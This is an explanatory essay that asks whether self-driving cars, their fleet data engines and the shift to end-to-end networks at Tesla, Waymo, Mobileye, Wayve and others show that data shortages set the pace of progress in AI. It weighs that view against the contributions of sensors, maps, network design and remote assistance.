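# Self-driving cars as a model for progress in other fields of AI: the role of data and the limits of the comparison

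## How self-driving cars are built and what their recordings contain

A self-driving car is a road vehicle with sensors, a computer, and software that steers, accelerates and brakes. Some need a person in the driver's seat who watches the road. Others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and in late 2026 companies sell rides in such cars in the United States, China and the Gulf. People who argue about progress in AI often cite these cars as a precedent. They claim that a lack of recorded driving, rather than a lack of new algorithms, held self-driving back, and that other fields, robotics above all, will advance the same way once somebody collects enough recordings of the work.

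Judging that claim takes some knowledge of what the software does with a recording, and of what a recording has in it.

### Modules and end-to-end networks

Engineers have traditionally split driving into three jobs. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions of lorries and cyclists or the colour of a traffic light. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, which a controller then converts into steering, throttle and brake. Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, told Ross in *The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars* that prediction was by far the most troublesome part, because the software has to predict what people will do.

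Suppose a self-driving car in a country that drives on the right is turning left across oncoming traffic, at a green light with no arrow. An oncoming car is 60 metres away and doing 15 metres a second, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb of the side street. In a system of separate modules, perception finds the green light in the camera image. It gets the oncoming car's distance from the lidar, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses, and its speed from the radar. It then passes on a list containing one car, with its position and speed, and one pedestrian, standing still. Prediction adds likely futures to the list. The car will probably go straight on and reach the junction in four seconds, and the pedestrian may step out. Planning then compares candidate paths. A turn begun now would take five seconds to clear the oncoming lane, so the planner rejects it and has the car move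 slowly to the middle of the junction and stop. The system runs the whole calculation again a fraction of a second later. When the oncoming car has passed and the pedestrian still has not moved, the planner chooses the turn.

Engineers can inspect the data passed between any two modules of such a system. But *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) notes that information gets lost between modules and errors compound. If the oncoming driver slows down and waves the car through, and the list has no entry for a wave, the planner gets no information about the wave. If perception gets the speed wrong, prediction gets the arrival time wrong, and the planner chooses badly because of an error made two steps earlier.

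An end-to-end network replaces the chain with a single model, trained as a whole, that takes in camera images and outputs a steering command or a path. Naumann and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA built a simple one. At the same left turn, it receives three pictures (ahead, left and right), the car's own speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and an instruction such as "turn, in 20 metres, by 90 degrees". It returns fifteen points that mark where the car should be at every fifth of a second for the next three seconds. The network contains no explicit list of objects that would include an oncoming car. If training went well, pictures of a car approaching the junction produce fifteen points bunched up short of the oncoming lane, which amounts to waiting, and pictures of a clear road produce an arc into the side street. All three pictures come from the same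 instant, so this particular model has little information about the other car's speed. The team kept the model simple because they wanted to study the effect of data rather than build the best driver.

Opinion on end-to-end driving has shifted. Speaking to Ross about five years after joining Toyota in 2015, Pratt named NVIDIA as a company that had tried it and said that it had generally not worked very well. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now uses a partly end-to-end approach. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company has merged many specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, into a few large models, which also receive a detailed map as input. A separate layer in the car still checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, so no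 single network runs from pixels to steering unchecked.

### What a car records

A well-equipped car saves video from its cameras, the three-dimensional outline of its surroundings from lidar, and the speeds of nearby objects from radar. It also logs its own position and speed, the angle of the steering wheel and the pressure on the pedals. Cameras can read signs and the colours of lights, lidar measures shape and distance, and radar still works in heavy rain or fog. Waymo calls the combination indispensable, but it has a stake in that claim because all its cars use all three. Tesla relies on cameras. The disagreement matters here because a fleet's sensors determine what its recordings can contain.

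For someone who wants to train a model, the valuable part is the pairing. At any moment the recording holds the situation, and the next three seconds of the same recording hold what the driver did about it. In most machine learning somebody has to supply the right answer; to teach perception, for instance, people or other software must go through the images and mark each pedestrian. A human driver supplies the right answer about steering and braking just by getting to work. Training a model to reproduce such recorded actions is called imitation learning. With a path of fifteen points, its simplest version adjusts the network until this average is as small as possible over all the recordings:

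error = (1/15) × Σ √[(x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)²], for t = 1 to 15

Here (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) is the point the network predicts for step t, and (xₜ, yₜ) is where the driver actually took the car.

Recording drives still costs money for sensors, storage and transmission. The recordings also include drivers' mistakes. They show one acceptable action where there may have been several, and they leave out the driver's intention. At a fork in the road, the recorded path makes sense only to someone who knows where the driver was heading, so Naumann and colleagues had to infer this afterwards. Their software matched each drive to a map to identify turns and lane changes. They accept that a small share of the resulting labels is wrong.

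Their collection also gives an idea of what ordinary driving consists of. It covers 8,192 hours and more than 400,000 km of driving in over ten countries. Three cameras each took ten pictures a second, which comes to nearly 900 million images. About 52% of the driving is urban and 36% is on motorways. About 84% is in daylight, and 5% is on snow or ice. The car is keeping to its lane in 91.8% of the selected data and changing lanes in 3%. Turns make up the other 5.2%, or roughly 430 hours, but that figure doesn't separate difficult left turns across traffic from easy right turns.

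### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

One of the two ways to check how well a model drives is an open-loop test, which plays the model a recording it has not trained on and measures how far the model's path is from the driver's. Naumann and colleagues took their test recordings from different regions than the training data, so the model could not score well just because it had seen the same junctions in training.

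Open-loop tests are cheap to run, but they can penalise safe driving and miss real errors. If the human driver let two gaps in the traffic go by and the model would safely have taken the first, the test counts an error. If the model tends to drift 20 centimetres towards the kerb, this barely affects the result, because the next picture comes from where the human driver was and the drift never builds up. Waymo likens the method to stepping into a video replay, in which the other cars move but do not react to the software.

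In a closed-loop test, the model's actions affect what happens next. In a simulator, the car goes where the model steers it, the next images show the view from there, and other traffic brakes or swerves in response. The NVIDIA team ran its networks this way too, with a controller of fixed rules turning each path into commands, and measured the average distance between failures. Closed-loop simulation also makes reinforcement learning possible, in which a model improves by trial and reward instead of by copying. Companies run these simulations on a large scale. Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched a simulator in November 2026 that can produce up to 100,000 km of driving a day. According to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Baidu equates a day's output with about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver.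 The comparison holds only to the extent that simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

### Driver assistance, driverless operation and where each applies

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At level 2, driver assistance, the software steers and controls the speed while a person in the car must watch the road and take over when needed. Miles driven this way are supervised miles. At level 4, nobody in the car has to watch the road or take over, but the software drives only under stated conditions. Level 4 miles with nobody responsible in the car are driverless miles. Level 3 software hands control back to a person on request, and level 5 software would drive anywhere a human could.

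Tesla's Full Self-Driving is, despite the name, a driver-assistance system that the company hopes to make driverless. Waymo calls this route a "false summit", arguing that a human supervisor compensates in exactly the situations the software still has to learn to handle. Electrek interpreted the remark as aimed at Tesla in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, though Waymo's post doesn't name Tesla.

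A driverless car's operational design domain is the stated set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and traffic in which it is meant to drive. Pratt pointed out to Ross that narrowing the domain, for example by keeping the car slow enough to stop for anything, makes the problem much easier. Operators widen and narrow the domain over time. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and let them back gradually from the end of July, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

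Driverless cars can still get advice from staff at a distance, called remote assistance, when they cannot determine how to proceed. Hubbard, citing the California regulator's figures, reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles.

### Four meanings of "miles"

Arguments about data rely heavily on mileage, but a mileage figure can mean at least four things. Miles driven are the total on the cars' odometers. Miles recorded are those for which the car saved sensor readings, even if only temporarily. Miles uploaded are those whose recordings reached the developer, and miles used in training are those whose recordings were used to train a model. Each number can be far smaller than the one before it, because a car can overwrite most of its sensor readings, sending video over a mobile network is expensive, and another hour of empty motorway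 adds little to a collection that already has many.

Companies mostly publish miles driven. Waymo (2026) reports 270 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026, while Naumann and colleagues trained on at most about 250,000 miles. Waymo's total is about a thousand times larger, but it doesn't show how much driving Waymo trained on. The company says its systems extract the relevant parts from millions of miles a week, label them automatically and retrain the models on them. The industry calls this cycle a data engine or flywheel.

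What a model can learn from a recorded mile also depends on who was driving. It can learn to imitate a human driver, but copying the software's choices on a driverless mile would only teach it what the software already does. Driverless miles are useful instead for the mistakes they record and the situations that the developer had not thought of. The number of rides doesn't show how many miles were driven, since Hubbard notes that 47.9% of the 33.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard. The sensors can still record the road on those trips.

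### Who runs driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. It was running in 15 American cities at the end of October, and its next planned markets included London and Tokyo (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Sherwood News, citing TechCrunch, reported half a million paid Waymo rides a week in the spring, and Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March. The company discloses little about the size of its fleet. Bloomberg estimates that it has at least 3,600 cars across ten metropolitan areas, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in the United States and expanded its service area in July.

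China's largest operator is Baidu's Apollo Go. Drawing on the company's results, *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that by October Apollo Go was present in 30 cities, including some where it was still testing, such as London and Hong Kong, and that its cars had covered more than 390 million "autonomous" km. That term can include driving with a safety driver in the car, so the total is not directly comparable with Waymo's driverless total. Baidu reported about 34 million km worldwide for the third quarter, less than Waymo drove in California alone. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go provided 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, or about 260,000 a week.

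Two other Chinese companies have fleets approaching Waymo's in size. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later, according to 刘 (2026), in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？*; WeRide earns over 90% of its robotaxi revenue outside China. Expansion within China was interrupted in the spring. On 31 March, more than a hundred Apollo Go cars froze at once in Wuhan, some on elevated roads with passengers inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese government suspended new permits nationwide a few weeks later, which stopped companies from adding cars or expanding to new cities. By November, Pony.ai's chief executive was telling investors that regulation was moving in a good direction, and the company planned to have 3,500 cars by the end of the year.

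## The view that data was the constraint and other fields should collect more

The idea that data sets the pace of progress in AI predates driverless taxis. In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, urged people who work on language to gather data instead of looking for elegant theories. Their paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, drew its evidence from speech recognition and machine translation, then the biggest successes in the field. Sorting documents by topic is much easier than either, but it had not been as successful. They argued that this was because people transcribe speech and translate documents every day for practical reasons, so researchers already have a large stock of inputs paired with correct outputs. For sorting documents, somebody has to pay skilled people to write out the answers.

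With enough of this free data, simple models that mostly memorised short sequences of words beat more elaborate models trained on less data. Sometimes more data made a failing method work. James Hays and Alexei Efros wrote a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It gave poor results when it had thousands of pictures to choose from, but the same algorithm gave quite good results with millions.

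This account fits driving about as well as it fits translation, because drivers, like translators, leave a record of right answers as they go about their day. Halevy and colleagues also warned against throwing away rare events, because many rare events are common when taken together, and this is true of roads too. But their optimism was conditional, since they wrote that a big enough collection could contain a complete model of some tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

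### Datasets over algorithms

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross turned the idea into a claim about timing. He worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six famous advances.

| Advance | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
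| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects in images, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

On average, the algorithms were about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often lie unused in the literature until somebody collects the right data, and that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude.

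The averages are less impressive than they look. Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm from its first publication, although by his own description five of the six systems used a later variant. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014, so dating the algorithm from then cuts the delay from 25 years to none. He treats the datasets differently, dating Watson's documents from their last update, a year before the match, though Wikipedia, one of the main sources, had been online for ten years.

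Wissner-Gross also picked the cases from the most publicised successes, which leaves out datasets that produced no breakthrough and problems where the data existed long before a method that could use it. Researchers tend to build a dataset for a task when the task looks nearly within reach, so a short gap between dataset and breakthrough would be normal even if data had never been scarce.

Computing power explains the timing at least as well. By his measure, the delay between hardware and breakthrough would be close to zero in every case, because each team used the machines of its day. He mentions hardware only in passing. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, and its library of grandmaster games helped mainly in the opening. The Atari "dataset" was a collection of games that the program played to generate its own experience, not a set of recordings,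 so it is an odd precedent for sending out cars with cameras.

Wissner-Gross also guessed that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams and write long compositions within a few years. Machines now do both, but they use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and far more computing power than anyone used for such models in 2015. His claim that a good algorithm can go unused for lack of data is defensible, but his six cases don't show that this is the usual reason for delay.

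### Tesla's data engine

The best-documented application of the thesis to driving is at Tesla, where Andrej Karpathy became director of AI in 2017. According to Electrek's *Tesla’s AI director gives insights into Autopilot’s computer vision and neural net*, he told a conference eleven months into the job that he had stopped losing sleep over models and algorithms and was now losing it over datasets. He also called Tesla's 250,000 cars robots, which made them the world's largest deployment of robots.

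Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the commercial version of the argument at an investor event in April 2019. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), he called the fleet Tesla's big advantage, one that nobody else had, and compared it to the advantage that Google's search engine gets from people using it. This is the data flywheel, in which use produces data, data improves the product, and a better product attracts more use. Musk added that the network was "watching and learning" whether or not the driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance. The learning happens at Tesla, where engineers train the next version of the network on recordings that the cars pick out and send. The network in a customer's car doesn't change as the car drives.

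*Andrej Karpathy Talks Tesla Autopilot & Multi-Task Learning* (Morris, 2019) describes Karpathy's version of the data engine, in which engineers repeatedly add the deployed network's errors to the dataset and retrain. In a February 2020 talk, Karpathy used stop signs as one example. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* lists some of the forms that make them hard to detect, such as signs waved by construction workers, carried on the sides of school buses or covered by foliage. If a network found stop signs in plain view but missed some of those behind leaves, the cycle would go roughly as follows.

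1. **Shadow mode.** Tesla sends the network to customers' cars, where it runs without steering. A driver comes to a halt at a junction where the network has detected no sign. Software in the car compares the network's output with the driver's behaviour, with the older network and with the radar. A mismatch means that something may be wrong, though the driver may only have stopped for a cat.
2. **Triggers.** A trigger is a condition, checked in the car, that marks a few seconds of recording as worth keeping. One might be "the driver stopped and the network detected no reason to". Another might be a sign that the network detects in one frame and loses in the next. Leaves are hard to describe in a rule, so engineers can also train a small network on the few examples they already have and use that as the trigger.
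3. **Upload.** The car sends Tesla the marked clips and not the rest of the day's driving.
4. **Labelling after the fact.** At 60 metres the sign is a few red specks among leaves, but at 10 metres it is plain to see. Labelling software has the whole clip, so it can follow the sign back from the clear view to the earlier frames and label it there too. It can also use networks that are too slow to run in a car, and people check the results.
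5. **Tests.** Engineers turn the missed signs into a fixed set of tests for every later version of the network.
6. **Retraining.** The new examples go into the dataset, the team trains the network again, and the new version goes out in shadow mode.

Karpathy described a far bigger run of this cycle in June 2021. Tesla wanted to drop radar from its cars, so a network had to estimate the distance and speed of other vehicles from camera images alone. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that the team repeated the cycle seven times, using more than 200 triggers; Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* puts the exact number at 221. This produced a 1.5-petabyte dataset of one million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects. About 20 people worked on nothing else for four months, according to HackMD's *Tesla Vision*,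 a set of notes on the talk.

A million ten-second clips is only about 2,800 hours of driving, roughly a third of NVIDIA's collection. The size of the fleet gave Tesla a huge amount of driving to choose from, rather than a huge training set. Tesla used the triggers to select clips. Some fired when two cameras, or the cameras and the radar, gave conflicting results. Others detected situations that engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances and cars with things tied to the roof.

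Dynamically Typed reports that the new network had higher precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and higher recall (the share of real objects that it detects) than the system it replaced. The HackMD notes record one comparison in which the old system detected a stationary object from 110 metres away, while the car with the new network was already slowing at 180 metres.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the data, because Tesla changed several things at once. The network had a new design that merged images from eight cameras and combined them over time, and it trained on a cluster of 5,760 graphics processors. Karpathy told the audience that in his experience "success is guaranteed" when a large network trains on a large, clean and diverse dataset. A fleet supplies at most two of those four conditions, the dataset's size and diversity. Cleaning the data took human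 reviewers, large offline networks, and radar readings from cars already on the road. Tesla was by then building new cars without radar.

People were the other scarce input. When an audience member asked whether software could come up with the triggers, Karpathy doubted it. He said that general triggers would not match the ways the network fails, and that a person has to intuit that driving in and out of tunnels will be a problem. So in 2021 the data engine could only look for kinds of problems that an engineer had thought of or that showed up as a mismatch.

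### Automatic failure mining

Later systems need less of that foresight. *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022), from the robotaxi developer Motional, describes an intermediate stage. Motional ran its cars' recordings through a powerful perception system in the cloud and stored hundreds of attributes for each scene in a database. Engineers could then search for every occasion on which a car cut in front, for example. Objects that the cloud system found and the car had missed went straight into a training set. This helps when a company moves to a new city. In Santa Monica, Motional's cars began to meet pedestrians carrying surfboards, which had not been an issue in Las Vegas or Pittsburgh.

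In May 2026 Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, announced Meteor, a tool that attempts the part Karpathy thought so hard to automate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe in *Driving The Long Tail* how it works on a collection of millions of hours of driving. First, a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, writes a description of about 120 words for every clip and scores the clip for qualities such as visibility and rarity. Meteor then reviews cases the current driving model got wrong and proposes a cause.

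In one example, the proposed cause is that the model has trouble recognising a person whose head or legs are out of view. Meteor writes search queries for similar cases, such as a torso with no visible legs, or feet hidden behind a car's bonnet, and runs the model on the clips it finds. If the error on these clips is much higher than average, the weakness is real and the clips go into training. Otherwise, the first failure was probably a fluke. When the collection has too few examples, a generator called Genario produces synthetic ones. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) shows it varying the light, the weather and the position of obstacles.

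Behind this lies a change in what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all the data. Imagine that one scene in ten million contains a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, and that the model fails every time. If a failure counts as an error of 1, the average rises by one ten-millionth, and training has almost no incentive to fix it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore propose a different target:

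min over θ, max over s, of E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here s is a scenario that words can describe, such as "motorcyclist lying in the road", and G(s) supplies real or synthetic variations on it. Each variation pairs an input x with a correct answer y. The driving model f has adjustable parameters θ, and ℓ measures how far its output is from y. E is the average error over the variations of one scenario. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average error (the max), and training then adjusts θ to reduce it (the min). An older technique called boosting also concentrates on failures, but one example at a time, so a few mislabelled images can distort its training. Averaging over a whole scenario makes this much less likely.

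Meteor's developers define a reproducible failure as one that Meteor can name, so the tool would miss a weakness with no obvious description in words. Neither post gives a figure for how far errors fell once Meteor was in use. Still, Mobileye calls more data "necessary, but not sufficient", even though it receives uploads from more than 8 million vehicles every day and has good reason to praise large fleets. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in a companion piece, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, that simply collecting more data brings diminishing returns.

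Tesla has also changed its methods and now drives with a single end-to-end network. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, described how the company collects data for it. Tesla still uses triggers, along with small networks that look for particular scenes, and it constantly compares what the model predicted with what then happened. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy said the fleet produces 500 years of driving a day. At that rate, it matches the 2,800 hours of the 2021 dataset in under a minute. But he said most of this driving is boring, and that collecting everything and filtering it later would be a tremendous waste.

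According to Elluswamy, the company needs the unusual recordings so that the network learns the right reasons for an action. The network has to turn about 30 seconds of input from eight cameras, some two billion units of data, into two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. With so much input, it can easily learn to respond to something that merely tends to accompany braking. His example of success is a motorway clip in which the car ahead starts to skid, and the Tesla brakes firmly before that car hits the barrier and bounces back into the lane. A single clip can't show how often the network gets this right or how often it brakes unnecessarily.

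The use of simulation has advanced the most. In 2019 Karpathy explained the limits of driving simulators to investors, then discussed finding errors with the fleet (CleanTechnica, *Tesla Autonomy Day*, 2019). Tesla now uses fleet recordings to train a simulator, a network that generates the next camera images from the current ones and the car's steering and pedals. Engineers can take a year-old incident in which the car passed too close to a pedestrian and test the newest driving network in a simulation of it that responds to the network's actions. Even bad driving is useful for training the simulator, because it only has to reproduce what follows from an action. Elluswamy still considers evaluation the hardest part of the work. He said that a network simply trained on more and more human driving can do very well in open-loop tests and still not drive well.

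### The argument in premises

Elluswamy calls the driving network a foundation for robotics in general. With some added recordings from Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, the same video generator produces plausible scenes of a robot walking through a factory or opening a drawer. That is some way short of a robot opening a drawer. It also points to a different conclusion from the usual one, since robots that could learn from car recordings would need fewer recordings of their own. People who cite self-driving as a precedent more often mean that each field should copy the method and collect its own data. Their argument can be set out like this:

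1. A shortage of recorded driving was the binding constraint on self-driving, meaning that more of any other input would have helped little.
2. Fleets of recording cars removed that constraint.
3. Other fields, robotics above all, are now short of data in the same way.
4. Therefore those fields need fleets of their own.

The history of sensors, computing and network design can help test the first premise, that data was the constraint. If driving software improved sharply when engineers changed the method but kept the same recordings, data was not the only thing in short supply. Experiments that train the same model on increasing amounts of driving data and fit a scaling law to the results can also help, because a model that is short of data should improve a good deal when trained on more.

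The second premise depends on whether fleets record enough of the rare events that cause crashes, and on what it takes to show that a car is safe with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's timeline fits the premise poorly. The company already had its fleet in April 2019, when Musk expected robotaxis with no one in them the following year, but Elluswamy dates the first public rides without a safety monitor to early 2026. A defender of the premise can reply that the fleet was still too small or that Tesla was collecting the wrong data. Musk himself named ten billion miles as the amount needed for safe unsupervised driving, and Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that the fleet passed that mark in 2026. But the claim that a field needs more data is hard to disprove if nobody can say beforehand how much is enough.

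Robotics is the main test of the third premise. Halevy and colleagues' condition matters here because people wash dishes as routinely as they drive, but washing dishes doesn't normally leave a record of their hand movements.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires a fleet to be the best way to get the missing data. Language models, mathematical systems and software agents are relevant to this fourth premise because they advanced without fleets of recording machines. The Atari program in Wissner-Gross's own table also had no fleet, and got its data by playing the games itself.

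## The view that methods and engineering mattered as much

Waymo was the first company to remove the driver, and it did so with a small fleet. If a shortage of recorded driving had been what held self-driving back, the company with the most cars on the road should have been first. Waymo's first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads took ten years and the next 10 million took one, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Most of those miles were driven with a safety driver in the car. In October 2020, not long after reaching 20 million miles, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the streets are wide and the weather is mostly dry.

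People who stress methods and engineering accept that Waymo needed those miles, but argue that data was one input among several and that the others can partly replace it. For example, a car that measures a distance does not have to learn to estimate it from data. If they are right, the first premise of the data argument is false, even though every driverless car needs data.

### Waymo's ten lessons

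In August 2026 Waymo published ten lessons from more than 200 million driverless miles. Two are about data from the road, and the other eight are about sensors, maps, simulation, designing and checking models, and the process for deciding that a car is ready.

Waymo uses its three kinds of sensor partly as backups for one another, but they also reduce what the software has to learn. Lidar and radar measure the distance and speed of other vehicles, whereas Tesla needed a million selected clips to teach its camera network to estimate them. Waymo's engineers still have to teach the software to identify objects and predict what they will do next.

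Maps similarly reduce how much a car has to learn. A high-definition map records a city's lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights in fine detail. At a complicated junction, a car with a map can look up which of several lights applies to its lane, even in fog, instead of working it out from its cameras. Waymo compares the map to a memory. It frees the car's computer to work on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. However, each city has to be mapped before the service opens, and the map has to be kept current. Waymo has largely automated this work.

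Waymo's approach to model design is close to the data view. It wants its few large models to learn what matters from data "rather than brittle human priors", and it expects them to keep improving with more data and computing power. But the largest models are too big to run in a car, a problem that more recordings would make worse. Waymo's engineering solution is to train a big "teacher" network and then train a smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

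Some of the missing knowledge comes from outside driving. Even a large fleet rarely encounters a police officer directing traffic around a crash with hand signals. Waymo uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret such scenes and pass hints to the driving software. The model is too slow and too poor at judging space to control the car, so a faster network still does that. The hints still depend on data, but Gemini learned from enormous amounts of text and images that no car had to record.

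Another lesson is how to review driving when there is too much for people to check. Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week, and its simulator has produced tens of billions. An "AI critic" searches this driving for anything unsafe, illegal or merely uncomfortable, so that engineers can spend their time on the hardest cases. Waymo argues that without a separate critic, the driving software would be evaluating its own performance.

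The two lessons about road data are the flywheel and the value of driverless miles, for which Waymo thinks there is no substitute. This is a strong claim for the importance of data, but it concerns driverless miles, which a fleet of customers' cars with drivers in them cannot supply.

Waymo has a commercial interest in its reading of the history, which makes the costs of its maps as well as its sensors look necessary. Tesla has the opposite interest. According to a transcript from AllMind AI, Elluswamy told investors in July 2026 that "so-called experts" had always claimed a safe car needs lidar, radar and detailed maps, and that Tesla's driverless taxis had disproved this with cameras alone. He cited 380,000 driverless miles. Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that the average American drives more than that in a lifetime.

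The total has grown a great deal since July, and it is now hard to defend calling lidar "indispensable" for every driverless service. Waymo's post reports no experiment in which the company removed a sensor or a map and measured the effect, so its record shows that the combination works but not how much each part contributes.

### What new network designs made possible

Some of the biggest changes in method came when companies already had large fleets. In those cases, we can ask what the new design did that more footage for the old one would not have.

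**A single view from above.** The older approach was to run a detection network on each camera's image separately. When a long lorry is beside the car, one camera may show the cab, the next a stretch of trailer and a third the rear wheels. The system produces three detections, each with its own estimate of distance, and hand-written code has to work out that they belong to one lorry. Training on ten times as much footage improves detection in each image but not the code that combines the detections, because that code doesn't learn.

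A bird's-eye-view network joins the camera views itself. Its output is like a grid laid on the ground around the car. For each square, the network uses learned weights to combine information from all the cameras that cover that spot, and estimates what is there. Since the output is in metres on the ground, training can penalise errors in the same units. The network can also carry the grid over from one moment to the next, so that a cyclist who disappears behind a van stays on it. The network that Tesla trained in 2021, which merged images from eight cameras, was of this general type. It also depended on the fleet, because engineers needed clips labelled in three dimensions to train it.

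**Motion as a sequence.** Prediction had a difficulty that more data could not cure. Imagine a one-way street with a traffic island in the middle. Half of all drivers pass 3 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 3 metres to the right. A network that must give a single answer x, and that training rewards for a small squared error, minimises

E(x) = ½(x − 3)² + ½(x + 3)² = x² + 9

The minimum is at x = 0, so the network predicts that the next car will hit the island. A million more recordings of the same street would not change this prediction. Using plain distance, as in the earlier formula for imitation learning, is hardly better, because every position from 3 metres left to 3 metres right, including the island, then has the same average error.

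The solution is to have the network output probabilities for different futures. A transformer can do this much as a language model writes text. Engineers divide motion into short steps from a fixed list, and the network predicts each step from the ones before it. Once it has sampled a first step to the left, it gives a high probability to another step to the left, so the path goes round the island. It can also predict several road users' motion together, so that one driver's braking changes the prediction of what the pedestrian will do next. Waymo researchers published a model of this kind, MotionLM, in 2023.

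Networks older than the transformer had already dealt with the island by giving several possible paths, each with a probability. The newer models handle the interaction between road users better and improve with scale. In It Can Think's *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up*, a robotics researcher points to Waymo's finding that motion prediction follows scaling laws, which gives companies a way to turn data and computing power into better driving. That is evidence for both views, because the change of method made each additional recording more useful.

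Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) reached most customers in early 2024. According to Tesla's release notes, it replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets with one end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips. Under the old system, a recording of a driver edging round a double-parked van could improve the car's planning only if an engineer studied the case and changed the code. With version 12, Tesla could train the network directly on that recording.

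Tesla had been collecting recordings for years by then. Teslarati reports that customers had driven over two billion miles with FSD by the third quarter of 2024, more than half of them on version 12. So they had driven at most about a billion miles before the switch to version 12, a tenth of what Musk later said was required. The fleet's data may still have been essential, since NVIDIA had tried end-to-end driving years earlier with far less data and, according to Gill Pratt, without much success.

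The British company Wayve committed to a single neural network from the start. Its founder, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company's pitch to investors in 2017 was to replace hand-engineered modules and high-definition maps with end-to-end learning. He remembers hundreds of meetings in which people objected that such a system would be unsafe or impossible to interpret. He says opinion has changed since then, largely because of large language models.

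Wayve sells its software to carmakers such as Nissan and has no big fleet of its own. It gathers recordings from dashcams, commercial fleets, manufacturers and robot operators, and trains one model on all of them. Some of the cars have only cameras, while others also have radar and lidar. Kendall thinks this variety is why the model adapts quickly. Wayve first drove in Tokyo in a Nissan it had not worked with before, and four months later journalists were riding in the car. That is a short time for a new country and a new vehicle, though a press ride can't show whether the car would be safe with nobody at the wheel.

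Kendall also argues that relying on data alone is impractical. He is sure that with unlimited data the current approach would lead to a car that can drive anywhere. But he says such a car would in effect be looking up its answers in a table, and no company could afford to build it or make it work technically. Wayve therefore puts much of its effort into learning more from each recording. One method is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Wayve's first, in 2018, had 100,000 parameters and produced images of 30 by 3 pixels. Its successor, GAIA, generates detailed scenes for several cameras at once. Kendall credits this training with behaviour that nobody programmed, such as edging forward at a blind turn until the car has a clear view. He gives no comparison with a network trained on the same recordings without a world model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

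### What remote assistance does

Remote assistance does not depend on training data, and driverless services would have started later without it. Suppose road workers have closed a driverless car's lane with cones, and the only way past is across a solid line. The software finds no path that it rates as both legal and safe, so the car stops and sends its camera images to a remote worker, who confirms that the lane is closed or suggests a route. The car then drives the route itself and keeps checking for traffic. Waymo has said that its remote staff do this sort of work, answering questions while the software stays in control.

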